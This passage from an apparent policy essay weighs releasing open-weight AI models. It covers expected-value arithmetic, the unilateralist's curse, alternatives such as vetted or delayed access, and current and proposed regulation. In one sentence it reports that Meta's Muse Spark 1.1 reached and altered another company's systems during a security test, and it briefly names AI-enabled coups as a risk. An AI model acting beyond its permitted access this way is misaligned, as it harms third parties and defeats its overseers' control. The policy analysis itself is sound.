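Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone gains lasting dominance during the 90-day wait, and that this would also be a loss of 100. With a perfect test, waiting is now worth 5.4 − 5 = 0.4. Publishing immediately removes some share *r* of the risk of dominance, so it is worth 2 − 5(1 − *r*). Publishing immediately is therefore better than waiting only if it removes more than 68% of that risk.

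The required share depends on how likely dominance is. If the chance is 10% instead of 5%, publishing is better when *r* exceeds 0.34. If the chance is below 3.4%, waiting is better even if the release would remove the risk completely.

The reply is weaker against a short test. If the danger of dominance is spread evenly over time, a 30-day wait carries a third of the risk, or 1.7 units. Waiting for a perfect test is worth 7.3, while publishing now is worth at most 2. Even waiting for a test that misses half of dangerous models is worth 2.8. The possibility of permanent dominance is therefore a much better argument against withholding a model indefinitely than against testing it for a month.

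Most of the earlier checks help to estimate *r*. A long lag lowers it, because others get a model too weak to counter the leader. A shortage of chips lowers it too. If the published model is good enough to matter in 80% of the cases where somebody might gain lasting dominance, and other institutions have the chips to use it in half of those cases, then *r* is at most 0.4, well short of 0.68.

The market check shows whether customers would switch, and the check on incentives shows whether the developer is likely to publish a successor before the model becomes too old to help. *r* can be negative if the release makes a race more dangerous or helps a government repress its citizens. The misuse check provides the 10% and the 100 on the other side of the calculation and does not affect *r*.

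The value of *r* also depends on the kind of dominance. Kimi K3 might do a lot to stop a firm from overcharging its customers, but that kind of dominance is rarely permanent. A self-improving laboratory or an AI-enabled coup is more likely to create lasting power, and there is much less evidence that published weights would prevent either.

### One optimist decides for everyone

Several developers may have similar models, and if any one of them releases its weights, everyone has to live with the result. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When many people can each take an action alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate of the benefits decides for all of them, and that estimate is often too high.

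Suppose publishing a model would do slightly more harm than good, with a net value of −1. Each developer independently estimates this value with a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is positive. A single developer has about a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is 1 − 0.84^*n*, which is 58% for five developers and 82% for ten.

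The developers could avoid the mistake by comparing their evidence or accepting a joint decision. Each could also set a stricter standard. If each of the ten publishes only when its own estimate exceeds about 1.1, the chance of a mistake falls back to 16%. If the release really were worth +1, at least one of them would still almost certainly estimate above 1.1 and publish.

In practice, developers' errors are correlated because they use many of the same tests and read the same research. This weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also means that sharing their assessments will not correct a mistake they all make. A similar problem arises when any one party can block a decision. If ten regulators each have a veto, the most pessimistic one can stop a release that would have done more good than harm.

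Careful developers could also lose the freedom to publish open models because of another developer's mistake. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) warns that incidents involving powerful open models could cause a public backlash in the United States and China.

### If the model will get out anyway

Waiting is worth less if criminals will soon get the same abilities from someone else. Thieves might steal the weights, or a rival might publish a similar model. Let *q* be the chance that, if the model is dangerous, the same harm happens anyway during the second period. Waiting for the perfect 90-day test is then worth 5.4 − 10*q*, leaving out the risk of dominance. Publishing now is still worth 2, so it is the better choice if *q* exceeds 34%.

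Open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so a developer could usually finish a 30-day or even a 90-day test of a frontier model before an open rival caught up. The argument that somebody else will publish soon is stronger against a developer that plans to withhold its model for a year.

Theft is harder to assess. A foreign intelligence agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so the theft may not help ordinary criminals. It could still give that state an advantage over countries without the model, which is a reason for wider access. A board should therefore ask how well it has protected the weights and who would be likely to steal them.

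### Other ways to give access

A developer has options between releasing a model's weights in full and keeping them closed. It could publish them later, or publish a smaller model while keeping the larger one closed. It could give vetted users special access, or sell the model as a service on equal terms, without refusing rivals or charging them more. Governments could also pay for open models. The table compares these options with full release, using scores that are judgments rather than measurements.

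| Option | Can anyone recall it? | Can the developer monitor use? | Protection from cut-off | Effect on dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | No | Hardly at all | Strong for users with their own chips | Spreads the model but not the chips |
| Delayed release | Until publication | Until publication | Strong after publication | Similar, but the developer keeps its lead for longer |
| Smaller version | Only the larger model | Only the larger model | Strong, but for a weaker model | Helps ordinary users more than rival laboratories |
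| Vetted access | Yes, if users do not hold the weights | Well | Weak | Depends on who chooses the users |
| Service on equal terms | Yes | Well | Better against the provider than against its government | Limits market power but not research dominance |
| Publicly funded open models | No | Hardly at all | Strong for users with their own chips | Potentially large if funding continues |

**Delayed release** works best when the developer has decided what it wants to learn during the delay. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019 while monitoring for misuse. If a developer sets a fixed release date but runs no test, defenders get time to prepare, but the board learns nothing about the model's dangers. A developer can also delay for commercial reasons and present the delay as a safety measure.

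A developer can release a smaller version of its model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. This can give people privacy and reliable access without giving criminals the developer's strongest model. But a rival laboratory gains little from a small model, so a company that publishes only small models cannot claim to be limiting the leading developer's power in research.

**Vetted access** can give defenders a strong model before attackers get one, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* compares this to restricted medical databases, but says AI would need a carefully designed system of its own. The main danger is that whoever approves the users gains power over them. Under the June order, federal agencies help developers choose trusted partners for early access. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute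 warned this process could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

**A service on equal terms** would address the fear that a provider will refuse to deal with its competitors, but the provider would still hold its customers' records, and its government could still order it to switch the service off. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The monitoring that helps a provider catch criminals can also expose other people's private work.

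A country that funds an open model can still depend on foreign developers if it pays only to adapt an existing one. Japan's government helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it came out in March. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on China's DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both countries can keep running the models they have, but they may need another Chinese release to build the next ones.

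None of the options provides both full recall and full protection from cut-off. One compromise would be to deposit a closed model's weights with trustees in several countries, who would give the weights to existing customers if the developer or its government cut those customers off for political reasons. Companies already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, for ordinary software. But the trustees would have to distinguish a political cut-off from a genuine safety recall, which would have been hard in the Fable 5 case.

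### Current rules on open releases

Many legal frameworks do not distinguish open models from closed ones, but the European Union's AI Act does, as Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains. The Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. Those providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

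The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that restrict use according to a company's size or require a separate commercial licence. The licences for K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify, because both require larger hosts to reach a separate agreement.

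The Act does not ban open releases, but a provider can do little to reduce a model's risks once other people control the copies. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compared rules in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. It proposes basing each model's degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment.

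Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The June order told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack and to decide which models the programme covers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It does not authorise the government to require a licence. Officials completed the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered.

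The framework apparently leaves out open models. Officials told American companies on 4 August that it would not apply to Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The headline *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a broader exemption. If the broader exemption is correct, the government asks to test only the models that developers can still withdraw.

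Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered another company's systems during a security test. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that it makes no sense to test the model's successor less strictly just because Meta planned to publish the weights.

Opponents say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models. A better answer is to test the open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, says formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, an objection that also applies to closed models. That is a good reason not to write particular test questions into law, but a legislator could require testing and let experts update the questions.

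State rules distinguish less between open and closed models. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. Open models get no exemption, but the state cannot block a release. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027.

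Congress may change how federal and state rules interact. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require audits of self-improvement.

US export rules currently have no general control on model weights like the one the Biden administration introduced in January 2025. That rule covered certain closed models and excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But the government can still act against a particular model. The Fable 5 order was the first known use of export controls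 to do so, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

China may restrict published weights more than online services, the reverse of what Washington does. According to Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, China's draft export rules, published on 16 October 2026, use thresholds that include 10²⁶ training calculations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten best models. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. The commerce ministry said the proposed restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services through apps and websites.

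The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register certain exports of the listed technologies, but that the government has not settled what counts as exporting an AI model. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the registration rule has not stopped all open releases.

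### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend on whether the ban covers publishing a model, hosting it or using it.

A ban on publication would be the easiest restriction to enforce against American developers, because few companies can train a frontier model and regulators know who they are. It would also apply before any copies existed. But it would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, so Americans could still download Chinese models unless the law covered those too.

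The law might also face a challenge in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In other licensing cases, American courts have required safeguards such as a short deadline for the government's decision and a quick appeal to a judge.

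A ban on hosting published weights comes too late to remove every copy. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that people share the weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on American clouds, and the US can regulate both. Governments ban guns and pirated films without expecting to eliminate them. He thinks a ban would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary companies.

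MacCarthy's argument works better for large models than for small ones. Few users other than governments and well-funded gangs own the hardware to run K3, so most have to rent machines from a company that regulators can find. Regulators have much less to control when a model fits on a laptop, because its users don't need to rent machines.

A ban on use by American businesses would do the least to prevent attacks. As Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement, those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

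MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate against dangerous models, as they already do against child-abuse networks and online scams. He would also require models to pass safety tests before entering the American market. That could influence a developer that wants American customers, but it would have less effect on one whose government wanted the model published.

A hosting ban would also weaken the digital sovereignty of countries that run open models on American clouds. It would do the most harm to law-abiding users without their own hardware, who are among the people that proponents of the anti-monopoly argument want to protect.
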